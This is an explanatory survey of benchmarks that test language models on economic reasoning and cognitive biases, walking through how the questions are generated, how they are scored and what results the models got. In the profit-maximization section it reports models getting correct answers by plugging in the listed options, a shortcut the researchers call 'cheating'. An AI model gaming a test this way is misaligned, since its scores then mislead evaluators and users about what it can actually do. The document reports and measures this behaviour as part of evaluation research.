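A person first wrote a few templates for each type of question, most with labelled fields such as {price} or {cost} for the numbers. GPT-4o was then instructed to move each template into the other domains while keeping the same fields. Because a rewrite can accidentally change the economics of a question, the team read every one and corrected it where necessary. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected templates in each perspective, which gave up to 40 combinations of domain and perspective for each type. In one of the resulting questions, Sophie is buying university textbooks, and the model has to calculate her consumer surplus from her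 demand function and a price. In another, John is buying hockey sticks.

The team also filled in some numbers and had a model solve the questions, since a wrong answer sometimes pointed to a mistake in the wording or the values. Editing the questions until the model succeeded could have made the benchmark easier for that model, but the team writes that they corrected only genuine mistakes and did not tune the difficulty.

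GPT-4o then wrote many close variants of each template, changing the objects and wording but keeping the domain, perspective and fields. This brought the total to about 30,000. The team spot-checked 500 templates per element and judged 99.88% of those valid.

Finally, a program fills each template with 20 sets of random values. It keeps them within limits that make economic sense, so that demand curves slope downward and equilibrium prices are positive. It then solves each question and fills in the options and the correct answer.

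Suppose that the program gives Sophie the demand curve P = 20 − 2Q and a price of $8. She keeps buying until one more textbook would be worth only $8 to her, so 20 − 2Q = 8 and Q = 6. Her consumer surplus is what the textbooks are worth to her minus what she pays. On a graph it is the triangle between the demand curve and the price:

consumer surplus = ½ × 6 × (20 − 8) = 36

With a demand curve of P = 30 − 3Q and a price of $15, the same program would compute Q = 5 and a consumer surplus of $37.50, so nobody has to write a new answer key.

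The random numbers are sometimes unrealistic for the story. In one published item, premium leather wallets sell for 3.64 each. The total number of questions is also unclear. 30,000 templates with 20 sets of values each would make 600,000 questions, but the preprint's counts for each setting add up to about 6.2 million.

GPT-4o both wrote the questions and took the test, which might have given it an advantage. To check this, Raman and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate the questions from scratch for three elements, including the one with the largest gap between the two models. Neither model's score changed significantly.

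Anyone can use auto-STEER to generate new questions. According to the preprint's abstract, this mitigates the risk that models will be trained to the test. Raman and colleagues make a weaker claim in the conference version, that it "could help to reduce the risk of data contamination".

### Different versions of the same question

Raman and colleagues presented questions to the models in different ways to find out how the models reached their answers. Suppose Sophie's question has the options 36, 48, 72 and 84. Of these, 48 is the total she pays, 72 is the result of forgetting to halve, and 84 is the total value of the textbooks to her.

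In the *shown* version, the model sees the question and all four options, explains its reasoning, and picks a letter. In the *hidden* version, it reasons from the question alone and sees the options only afterwards. A model that can compute the surplus should do equally well in both, so a lower score in the hidden version suggests it was using the options to reason in the shown one.

In the *replaced-option* version, the text "No other option is correct" replaces one of the four options. In a quarter of the questions it replaces the right answer and so becomes correct, and in the rest it replaces a wrong option. A model that always picked it would therefore score 25%, the same as guessing. If the text replaces 36 in Sophie's list, a model that computed 36 will find no match, but one that only looks for a plausible number may choose 48.

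The *free-text* version doesn't show the tested model any options. GPT-4o mini reads the model's explanation and extracts the final number. The number counts as correct if it is within 2% of the right value and closer to that value than to any wrong option. For Sophie, anything from 35.28 to 36.72 would pass.

STEER-ME calculates normalized accuracy with the usual correction for guessing, which gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(n − 1) for a wrong one, where n is the number of options. It separately reports how often a model's top choice was not a valid option letter.

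### Results for 27 models

The team tested 22 open models and five closed ones, all from 2023 or 2024. To save time and money, they did not test every model on every element. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku answered questions on 35 elements, the open models on 20, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 13. The experiments used 21,000 questions, $12,440 in fees to OpenAI and Anthropic, and 9.8 years of GPU time. For STEER, Raman and colleagues had used 134,750 questions but only $4,800 and about a year and a half of GPU time. The extra versions probably account for much of the difference, since most models were tested on eight of them for each element.

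o1-preview was the most accurate model on the 13 elements it was tested on. It did well even on profit maximization, where every other model scored close to chance. None of the other 26 models was consistently the best of that group, and even the large ones did badly on at least a few elements.

The closed models could usually read basic properties off a demand or labour supply function, but they did much worse on problems that take several steps of optimization. Questions about production were often harder than questions about consumption. The hardest element was dynamic profit maximization, a two-stage problem in which the calculations depend on each other. Questions about whole markets were easier than questions about production or consumption, largely because they give the demand and supply functions and a model only has to add them up.

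Today's reasoning models are far better at mathematics than any of these 27, so the error rates describe the models of 2024. The kinds of error are more likely to remain relevant.

### Trying out the options

One profit-maximization item is about John, who makes leather wallets. His output is 3.97 × K^0.45, where K is his capital. He has 3.3 units of capital and can add more for the next day, which costs the square of the amount added. The next day's price is uncertain but averages 2.74, and he values the next day's revenue at 37% of its amount. The question is how much capital he should add, and the options are 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09.

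The method that the element should test is to write the profit as a function of the added capital x:

profit = 0.37 × 2.7436 × 3.97 × (3.3 + x)^0.45 − x²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.81 × (3.3 + x)^−0.55 = 2x, so x is about 0.44.

There is a shortcut, which is to put each option into the profit formula and pick the largest result:

| Added capital | Profit |
|---|---|
| 0.44 | 7.10 |
| 0.14 | 7.01 |
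| 1.1 | 6.64 |
| 0.09 | 6.97 |

GPT-4o took the shortcut. It wrote out the formula for each option but said that 0.44 gave the highest profit without calculating any of the four profits. The answer was correct, but the transcript doesn't show whether GPT-4o compared the profits or guessed.

Raman and colleagues spot-checked correct answers on this element from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every one relied on the shortcut. They call this "cheating" and note that human test-takers do it too. Comparing the four profits would be sensible for someone who really had to choose among four amounts, but a business owner deciding how much to invest seldom has a list that is guaranteed to contain the best amount.

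A model that used the shortcut and did the arithmetic correctly would always find the right answer. GPT-4o scored only 33.2% with the options shown, about 8 percentage points better than guessing, so it must usually have made a mistake. Its score fell to 27.1% when the options were hidden during its reasoning.

The shortcut cannot work when the right answer is missing from the list, because it always returns a listed number. When "No other option is correct" was the right choice, accuracy dropped by 20.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.1% for o1-preview and 11.2% for GPT-4o. Even the strongest model seems to have relied partly on the listed answers.

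None of the models tested in free text got more than 10% of the profit-maximization questions right. The team left out o1-preview because they didn't have access to its reasoning. Lucky guesses are rare without answer options, so a free-text score of 10% is closer to 33.2% than it appears. A model that could solve 10% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 32.5% with four options. Raman and colleagues also attribute most of the gap between the hidden and free-text versions of this element to guessing.

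#### The options as a hint

A list of options can also help a model notice a mistake. In one item, a bedding brand has 820 urban customers, each with the demand function 18.1 − 1.51P, and 384 suburban customers, each with 75.44 − 8.68P. The question is how many units they will buy in total at a price of 8.4. Each urban customer buys 5.416 units and each suburban customer buys 2.528, so the total is 820 × 5.416 + 384 × 2.528 = 5,411.87.

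With the options hidden, GPT-4o worked out both quantities correctly but only added them, which gave 7.944 units for 1,204 customers. It then saw the four options, all in the thousands, and chose the smallest, 1,832.01. With the options shown from the start, it multiplied by the number of customers and chose correctly. A small multiplication error gave it 5,412, but it reported 5,411.87, the figure on the list.

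On this element, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 38% when the right answer had five digits to 72% when it had six. Larger numbers should not make the addition easier. Raman and colleagues suggest that they prompt the model to reason more carefully about the total, perhaps because they are obviously too large for a single customer.

STEER-ME compared the hidden and free-text versions on four elements with a large gap between the hidden and shown versions. The models nearly always did worse in free text. In the hidden version, a model with a wrong number could still get the right answer by picking the nearest option. But GPT-4o did better without options on producer surplus, the seller's counterpart of consumer surplus. In 78% of the cases where it gave the right number in free text but chose a wrong option from the list, that option was at least 10% off. This means it could work out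 the answer but then failed to match it to the correct option.

#### When none of the numbers is right

The replaced-option version also tests whether a model will reject every number listed. In the table below, recall is how often the model chose "No other option is correct" when that was the right answer, and precision is how often that option was right when the model chose it. The last column follows from the other two, given that the option was right a quarter of the time.

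| Model | Recall | Precision | Chose the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78% | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 70% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 61% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 45% | 41% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5% | 58% | 2% |

GPT-4o mini's recall is nearly as high as o1-preview's, but only because it chose the option so often. Claude 3 Haiku almost always picked a number, whether or not it was correct. Raman and colleagues write that the two Anthropic models were seldom correct when they chose the option, but by their figures the models were correct about 60% of those times.

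This matters outside a test because a manager who asks which of three suppliers to use may need to hear that all three are too expensive. Haiku's record suggests it would have recommended one anyway.

The team has since returned to multiple-choice tests in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, which Lundy lists as a 2025 working paper with Raman and Leyton-Brown.

### Right answers to a different question

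Some wrong answers would have been right for a slightly different problem, usually an easier or more familiar one. Raman and colleagues call these "near-miss" solutions and consider them especially worrying, because a user who cannot check the calculation may well believe them.

One example comes from questions about spreading spending over several years. Suppose you will receive $10,000 after one year and another $10,000 after two, and money loses 10% of its value to you for each year you wait. The first payment is worth 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000 today and the second 0.9² × $10,000 = $8,100, for a total of $17,100. Someone who treats both payments as arriving after one year gets $18,000. This mistake accounted for 36.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers on these questions.

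Another mistake was to use the wrong utility function. The questions specify a risk-averse person for whom each extra dollar of spending adds less than the one before. Such a person wants to avoid a year of plenty followed by a year of want. The best plan is to let spending change from one year to the next by the factor

[β(1 + r)]^(1/γ)

where β is the weight the person puts on next year compared with this year, r is the interest rate, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. With β = 0.95, r = 10% and γ = 2, the factor is the square root of 1.045, so spending should grow by about 2.2% a year. A person with linear utility and the same β and r would save everything for the second year, because each dollar saved is worth 4.5% more then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a formula suited to linear utility 11.0% of the time and GPT-4o 42.7% of the time.

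The models also confused two ways of deriving demand. *Marshallian* demand is what a shopper buys to get the most utility from a fixed budget. *Hicksian* demand is what a shopper buys to reach a fixed level of utility as cheaply as possible. Suppose apples cost $1 and melons $4, and utility is the number of apples times the number of melons. If a question asks for the best purchase on a budget of $60, the answer is 30 apples and 7.5 melons. If it asks for the cheapest way to reach a utility of 100, the answer is 20 apples and 5 melons, which cost $40.

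When the questions called for Hicksian demand, many wrong answers gave the correct Marshallian demand instead. These made up 51.2% of GPT-4o's errors and 48.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only 23.4% of GPT-4o mini's and 15.2% of Claude 3 Haiku's. The higher percentages do not necessarily mean that the stronger models misread the problem more often, because they are shares of each model's errors and the researchers could recognize the Marshallian approach only when the model carried it out correctly. If a weaker model confused the two and then made an arithmetic mistake, the count would not include that error.

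The questions themselves may have contributed. In the appendix, the Hicksian element has the same definition, word for word, as the Marshallian one, including the reference to "a budget constraint". This may be just a copying error, but if any of the questions mention a budget, it would be natural to start from it.

### The cost of a monopoly

This element is an exception in a benchmark about price takers, because a monopolist can affect the price. Models must compute the *deadweight loss*, the value that nobody receives because a monopolist sells less than competing firms would. The main mathematical step is finding the area of a triangle, but o1-preview was the only closed model that could do it consistently.

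Take Sophie's demand curve, P = 20 − 2Q, as the demand of a whole market, and suppose that the cost of producing one more unit is 2 + Q. Competing firms would produce until this cost equals the price, which happens at a quantity of 6 and a price of $8. A monopolist has to lower the price of every unit to sell one more, so its extra revenue is only 20 − 4Q. This equals the extra cost at Q = 3.6, and buyers will pay $12.80 each for that quantity. Another unit would then cost just 2 + 3.6 = $5.60 to make. The triangle is as wide as the missing output and as tall as the gap between price and cost:

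deadweight loss = ½ × (6 − 3.6) × (12.80 − 5.60) = 8.64

A common error was to measure the gap between the monopoly price and the competitive price, $12.80 − $8, instead of the gap between the monopoly price and the cost of an extra unit. The calculated loss would then be $5.76, which is a third too low. Some models also treated the cost of an extra unit as constant, often setting it equal to the slope of the supply curve. In this example, that would make the cost $1 per unit and the monopolist's calculated output 4.75 units instead of 3.6.

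The team found these errors by reading free-text answers, computing the number each mistake would produce, and checking how often the models gave that number. Almost 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers came from one wrong formula. GPT-4o was more likely to combine a wrong formula with a wrong cost. The models repeated the same few mistakes, so their low scores came largely from incorrect economics rather than random arithmetic slips. Computed answers make this diagnosis possible because a program can calculate the result of a specific misconception as easily as the right answer.

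### Exponents and other functions

Mathematical skill also explains part of the results. Many of the elements use *Cobb–Douglas* functions, in which output is a product of powers, such as K^0.3 × L^0.5 for capital K and labour L. The benchmark also has versions of these questions with linear functions, such as 3K + 5L, which need no exponents. For each model and element, Raman and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the two versions and compared it with the model's score on plain exponent questions, relative to its average score on the benchmark.

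Models that were relatively good with exponents lost less accuracy when a question involved them. The correlation was 0.774, so skill with exponents accounts for about 60% of the variation in the gap (0.774² ≈ 0.6). The reported p-value, about one in eight million, probably overstates the certainty, because it was calculated as if every pair of a model and an element were independent, and pairs with the same model are not.

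The models did considerably worse with Cobb–Douglas than with linear functions on questions about diminishing marginal products, but better on questions about returns to scale. Diminishing marginal products concern how much less each extra worker adds. With a linear function, every worker adds the same amount, so there is little to calculate. Returns to scale concern how output changes when all inputs grow together. With a Cobb–Douglas function, one only has to add the exponents. In the example they add up to 0.8, so doubling capital and labour multiplies output by 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

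A third family, the *Leontief* functions, describes inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as trucks and drivers. None of the three families was the hardest on every element.

### Rewording and changes of domain

Raman and colleagues also tried to estimate how much the wording of a question affects a model's answers. They calculated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers they could explain by the question's element, type, domain and perspective, and the version in which they presented it. For the five closed models, between 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 91% (o1-preview) of the variation remained unexplained. They infer that most of this remainder is due to rewording.

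The inference is weak. Suppose that a model has a 70% chance of getting any question right, however it is worded. The features would explain none of the variation, even though the wording had no effect. The unexplained variation also includes the effect of the random numbers. The tables behind the estimate are questionable too. For four of the five models, the statistic that measures a feature's effect is identical to four decimal places for domain, for perspective, and for element and type combined, which is unlikely if each was measured separately.

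Changing the domain usually had little effect on accuracy, but it had a large effect for the two *welfare theorems*. The first states that a competitive market in equilibrium is efficient, meaning nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The second states that a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if people start with the right resources. Accuracy was higher for consumer goods than for technology, by 0.657 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.48 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.278 for GPT-4o mini.

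According to the team, apples, chairs and mugs are typical of economics exercises, so the models recognized what the question was about. When the question was about technology, they often treated it as a real situation and gave no clear answer. A real technology market may well be inefficient, because a few firms can set prices or because one person's use of a product affects others. If the question states that the market is perfectly competitive, a model that hesitates has failed to apply the theorem. But if the model has to assume this, hesitating is reasonable, and the lower score for technology partly reflects the model's knowledge of real markets.

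## Cognitive-bias benchmarks: paired questions that differ in one detail

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment, such as letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate. Asking the same question with and without the arbitrary number can reveal this error even when nobody knows the right answer, for example when the question is how much of a budget to spend on advertising. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 pairs of questions and tested 20 models for 30 biases. Several later groups have reused their questions.

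### A budget question with and without an anchor

Every pair comes from a control template and a treatment template. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number one has just seen, and one of the pairs for it goes like this:

- *Control.* You are a marketing manager at a telecommunications company, and you have to allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. Which allocation level do you choose?
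- *Treatment.* The situation is the same, but the question begins with "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"

The model picks one of 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

GPT-4o filled in the type of manager, the organization and the task. The template included an instruction to leave numbers out of the task, because any number might act as an anchor. A separate number generator supplied the 87.

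GPT-4o filled the gaps in the control template, and a program then copied its words into the same gaps in the treatment template, so the two differ only in the planted detail. If GPT-4o had filled each template separately, it might have described a more urgent launch in one of them, and that difference could have affected the answers.

Each version goes to the tested model in a separate conversation, so the model cannot compare the two. It reasons freely about each, and a second call to the same model extracts the option it chose. In a random half of the tests, the options appear in reverse order to offset any tendency to pick those near the top or bottom of the list.

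To test for the framing effect, the treatment rewords a figure, so that a 90% success rate becomes a 10% failure rate. For status quo bias, the control presents option A as the current arrangement, and the treatment presents option B that way. A model shows the bias if it picks whichever option is current instead of picking the same option both times.

### Thirty biases and 200 managers

Malberg and colleagues took 188 cognitive biases from a chart, searched Google Scholar for each one in publications about management decisions, and selected the 30 with the most hits. They then replaced five that either duplicated another bias on the list or, like the placebo effect, were ones they didn't know how to test for in a language model. The number of hits is a rough guide to importance. For example, "conservatism", which here means revising one's beliefs too little, came second with 10,600 hits,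 but many of those publications may be about politics or accounting.

The scenarios were based on a standard classification of companies into 25 industry groups. GPT-4o named eight common manager roles for each group and wrote a decision for each role, which gave 200 scenarios. In one, a clinical operations manager at a pharmaceutical company decides whether to proceed to Phase 3 trials. The team read all 200 and regenerated the scenarios for three industry groups that had implausible ones. They then generated five tests for each combination of the 200 scenarios and 30 biases, for a total of 30,000 tests.

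Each bias therefore has 1,000 tests, but they all come from a single pair of templates, so any flaw in the pair's design affects every test.

The team checked 300 tests by hand, ten per bias, and found three with flaws that might affect the result, which suggests that the true rate is below about 3%. For seven of the biases, they also used a program to check whether the tests followed simple instructions, such as the ban on numbers. Compliance ranged from 96.7% to 100%. For anchoring it was 98.4%, so about 16 of the 1,000 tests contain a stray number. That number is copied into both versions of the test, which limits its effect. These checks show that GPT-4o mostly filled the gaps as instructed, but they provide little evidence about whether the templates measure the biases they are named after.

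The team measured diversity with several statistics, including Self-BLEU, which rises toward 1 as the texts in a collection share more wording. Self-BLEU was 0.72 for the new tests and 0.96 for each of two earlier sets. But one of those earlier sets covers only five biases and is entirely about student admissions, so a collection with 30 different pairs of templates would look more varied even if its 1,000 anchoring tests were nearly identical.

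### The bias score

In its simplest form, the score for a pair is

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the answer to the control and a₂ the answer to the treatment. The factor k is 1 or −1, whichever makes the score positive when the model shifts in the direction typical of people. Suppose that a model answers 4 and then 6 on a seven-point scale. The fraction is (4 − 6) / 6, or −1/3. If people would also give a higher answer in the treatment, k is −1 and the score is +1/3.

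Because the formula divides by the larger answer, the same shift counts for more at the low end of the scale. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reused 30 of the tests but divided by the length of the scale, which is six steps from 1 to 7:

| Control | Treatment | Size of score, Malberg and colleagues | Size of score, Kraishan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
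| 5 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The original score also depends on which end of the scale is numbered 1. Reversing the numbering turns answers of 4 and 6 into 4 and 2, which raises the size of the score from 1/3 to 1/2 even though the choices are the same.

Some tests measure each answer's distance from a reference point y instead:

score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

If the reference point is 90% in both versions and a model moves from 50% to 70%, its distance from the reference point falls from 40 to 20 percentage points. With k = 1, the score is 20/40 = 0.5, which means the model moved halfway to the reference point.

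### Random answers look biased

Malberg and colleagues included a program that picks options at random. Its average score is about 0 on every bias, which they present as a sign that the metric is fair. But when they averaged the absolute values of the scores, the program got 0.54, higher than the average of 0.36 for the 20 language models.

This is because random answers to the two questions in a pair differ a lot, in both directions. If the program answers 2 and 6 on one pair and 6 and 2 on the next, its scores are 2/3 and −2/3. The scores average 0, but their absolute values average 2/3.

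So the average size measures inconsistency as well as bias. A model could score 0.36 because the planted details consistently shift its answers in the direction of the human bias, or because its answers change erratically whenever the text changes. Rankings by average size are therefore hard to interpret, and the 20 models are close together, between 0.32 and 0.41. Six models tie for the lowest figure, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, among the most capable in the group, and Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest, which failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests. Malberg and colleagues doubt that Llama's low score reflects good reasoning.

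A harmless change can shift these figures by as much as models differ from one another. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models for nine of the biases, with and without a neutral user message earlier in the conversation. The message increased the average bias size by 0.02 to 0.09 in seven models but reduced it by 0.10 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fell from fourth-highest of the eight to lowest.

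Averages that keep the sign of each shift are safer, because random shifts cancel out. But a model that shifts strongly in one direction on half of the tests and in the other direction on the rest can still average close to zero.

### What 20 models did in 2024

Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some models, and most of the average scores were positive, meaning that the bias ran in the same direction as in humans. The highest were for information bias (0.54), the desire for information that cannot affect a decision, followed by in-group bias, survivorship bias and the framing effect (0.41 each) and anchoring (0.39). Two averages were strongly negative. The models tended to prefer change, the opposite of status quo bias, and they preferred to sell investments that had lost value, the opposite of the disposition effect, which is the tendency to sell investments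 that have gained value and keep those that have lost it.

Larger or more capable models were not clearly less biased. A single model's scores could differ widely between biases. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01 on loss aversion but 0.71 on the bandwagon effect, the tendency to side with the majority. GPT-4o, which had also written the test scenarios, scored above 0.6 on both. A company that wanted a model to review majority decisions would learn more from its bandwagon score than from its average across all biases.

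#### Details that should matter

In the framing test, the planted detail clearly should not matter, because both versions contain the same information. This is much less clear for some of the other tests.

The test for information bias, which produced the highest average, compares answers to two different questions. The control question is how confident the model is in a plan, and the treatment question is whether it needs more information. Someone can be fairly confident and still want to know more. The test is based on a medical experiment in which no result could have changed the patient's treatment, so further medical tests were pointless. The simplified version describes only a decision and a planned course of action, and more information might well be useful.

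In the test for risk compensation, the treatment adds a new regulation that makes a risky option safer. A model that becomes more willing to choose that option gets a positive bias score, even though it is sensible to take a risk more readily when the risk is smaller. Malberg and colleagues mention that some researchers explain the effect as rational economic behavior.

In the planning fallacy test, by contrast, the model *should* change its estimate, because the treatment reveals that similar projects ran late. The model shows the bias if it changes its estimate too little.

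The loss aversion test can make a model look loss-averse when it correctly picks the option with the higher average payoff. The model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble with an even chance of losing that amount or winning more than twice as much. The gamble pays more on average only if the prize is more than three times the sure gain, but the appendix says that it pays more without mentioning this condition. If the sure gain is $100, for example, a gamble with a $250 prize averages only $75, and the sure gain is the better choice for any prize between $200 and $300.

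#### Newer models

Kraishan gave the 30 reused tests, five for each of six biases, to seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered each version ten times per setting. Reasoning models did no better than the matching models without reasoning, even though psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thinking. The average size of the reasoning models' shifts was 0.03 larger, a difference that could easily be chance. The shifts also did not reliably shrink when a model reasoned for longer.

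Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction. All seven models leaned the opposite way on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (sticking with one's own failing decisions). This reversal may come from the sign of the scoring formula rather than from a remarkable change since 2024. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer. Kraishan's printed formula does the reverse, but Kraishan describes using the benchmark's k as specified. An ordinary framing effect would then get a negative score. Anchoring could still get a positive score if its k is the one for the formula with a reference point, which already counts a move up toward a high anchor as positive. The sizes of the shifts would be the same either way.

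Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring tests. With so few tests, the improvement is not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.057).

### 45 models and 220 handwritten templates

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases without control questions. The team worked with psychologists to write 220 templates by hand. A program filled each template in 25 ways from word lists and formulas, and the team presented each of the resulting 5,500 questions at five levels of detail. The models gave nearly 2.9 million responses in total.

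The team classified answers as biased, unbiased or unrelated. One of their examples is a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first is the better choice, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive. A model that picks the second has probably responded to the positive wording. This question doesn't need a paired version, because one can compute the right answer from the two rates.

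Another example is a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble averages 150 coins, and the team counts the sure coins as the biased choice. This scoring assumes risk neutrality, as STEER's does.

The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Larger models generally did better, but the gains shrank above 32 billion parameters. The scoring may partly explain the contrast with the 2024 results. A weak model that gives the same answer whatever the wording looks unbiased on paired questions, but here it can be wrong every time. However, an unrelated answer counts in a model's favor here, because only biased answers lower the score.

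Without a control, it is also hard to tell a bias from an ordinary mistake. If one of a question's three options is the biased choice, random guessing would produce biased answers a third of the time. A rate of 57.3% suggests that the model favors those answers, but a rate of 17.8% could consist largely of other errors. The program that extracted the answers adds some noise, because it inferred each choice from mentions of the options and nearby positive or negative words in the model's free text, and could misread a response that discusses several options.

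More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. Availability bias means judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, and the share of answers free of it rose from 72% at the lowest level of detail to 87% at the fourth. Some of the detailed prompts asked for objective and accurate answers as well as adding facts. Overattribution means blaming people's character for what their circumstances explain, and the share of answers free of it fell from 67% to 52% by the third level. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the added details drew attention to the misleading part of the story.

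### CogBias and the meaning of accuracy

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, define a bias as a systematic departure from a correct answer that one can compute, such as a probability that follows from Bayes' rule. This would remove much of the doubt about what a shift means. However, the benchmark combines four existing datasets, and only some of their questions have such an answer. The results are for GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, in that order:

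| Family of biases | Task | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | the paired tests of Malberg and colleagues | average shift from control to treatment, in percentage points | −4.3, −7.7, −2.7 |
| Information processing | choosing between two items | choices that depend on their order | 30%, 56%, 66% |
| Social | questions about people that lack the information needed to answer | "Cannot be determined" answers | 91%, 90%, 83% |
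| Response | opinion questions | choices of the first option (37% by chance) | 79%, 77%, 78% |

The social questions have a right answer, and the team can also check choices in the comparisons against reference rankings. Although opinion questions have no right answer, choosing the first option nearly 80% of the time is clearly a fault.

For the judgment family, "accuracy" means that the model's answer matches its own answer to the control question. The team found that a prompt intended to reduce bias lowered this accuracy by 4.4% and concluded that the prompt backfired. But the result shows only that the answers matched less often, and a model that reconsiders after a warning may change its answer because the new one is better. On the opinion questions, the same approach made choices much less dependent on position.

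The small shifts in the first row are also hard to interpret. Some biases should raise the answer and others should lower it, so the average of the raw shifts can be close to zero even if the individual biases are strong.

### Sixteen classic questions

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses 16 questions from well-known experiments on people. Six concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The team asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 each question 100 times, then sorted the responses into rational, human-like (the usual human error) and other.

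Newer and larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. But Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models imitate human preferences, and that more data and computing power help them find correct probabilities.

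When one of the four leading models answered a question 100 times, its responses usually all fell into the same category, so the repetitions mainly show how that model responds to one particular wording. The questions are also famous, so the models' training data may include the solutions. An experiment with new data partly addresses this concern by having the models forecast the next values of randomly generated series shown in charts. The three large models that could read charts estimated fairly accurately how strongly each value carries over to the next, while their smaller versions overestimated it, as people do. The large models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead.

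Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only three to four percentage points. On three questions about risk, the team also added a summary of typical human errors and told the models to avoid them. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%.

The trend in preferences may not have lasted. In the token experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues, GPT-5.6 was closer to risk-neutral than GPT-4.1.

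### When both answers are the same

One of the 16 questions consists of two choices:

- You receive $1,000, and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000.
- You receive $2,000, and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

In both cases, the safe option leaves you $1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves you either $1,000 or $2,000 richer. Most people take the safe option in the first case and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 responses, even though both choices appeared in one prompt, so the models could have compared them.

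The only error this pair of questions can reveal is inconsistency, where a model chooses the safe option once and gambles once. Expected utility theory allows a model to choose the safe option both times or gamble both times, but Bini and colleagues count only the consistently safe choice as rational and put consistent gambling under "other". Their scoring therefore adds the assumption that a rational chooser is cautious, whereas STEER marks caution as an error.

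In the budget question, a model that allocates 0% with and without the anchor gets a perfect score, and so does one that allocates 100% both times. At least one of these answers would be terrible advice, but the question gives no information about the company's sales or customers that would show which. Kraishan states that the score does not measure the quality of either answer.

A paired test can miss an error even when the question has a right answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly recommended abandoning Leyton-Brown's AI project, which had already cost $700 million. Suppose a second version put the money already spent at $10 million and the model again recommended abandoning the project. Its two answers would match, so it would appear free of the sunk cost fallacy, although it had turned down a gain of $73 million both times.

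## Budget and betting tests: consistency scored without an answer key

Researchers can also check whether a single set of preferences or beliefs could produce all of a model's answers to many questions. The best-known such test uses shopping decisions.

### What a purchase reveals

Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread rolls, and the prices change from one day to the next:

| | Apple | Roll | Model buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
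|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 rolls | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 rolls | $10 | $8 |

On Monday, the model could have bought Tuesday's basket for $8 and spent the other $2 on more food. It chose Monday's basket instead, which reveals that it prefers Monday's basket. On Tuesday, it could have bought Monday's basket for $8 but turned it down, which contradicts its earlier choice.

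Economists call this method revealed preference: choosing one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. By transitivity, a chain of purchases can also rank two bundles that the shopper never chose between directly. GARP, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, requires that no purchase contradict such a ranking. If A ranks above C, the shopper must never buy C when A would have cost less. (If A costs exactly the same, buying C is allowed, because the two might be equally good.)

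The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function makes every purchase the best one the shopper could afford. If such a function exists, there is always one that rises with the amount of each good and never rises faster as the amounts grow. Usually many different functions fit the same purchases.

To find out whether one exists, a program looks for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each day, which is the value of an extra dollar on that day. For any two days s and t, these must satisfy

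u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at day t's prices − amount spent on day t)

For the apples and rolls, the first condition requires Tuesday's utility minus Monday's to be at most −2λ(Monday), so Tuesday's basket is worse. The second requires Monday's utility minus Tuesday's to be at most −2λ(Tuesday), so Monday's basket is worse, and no numbers satisfy both conditions.

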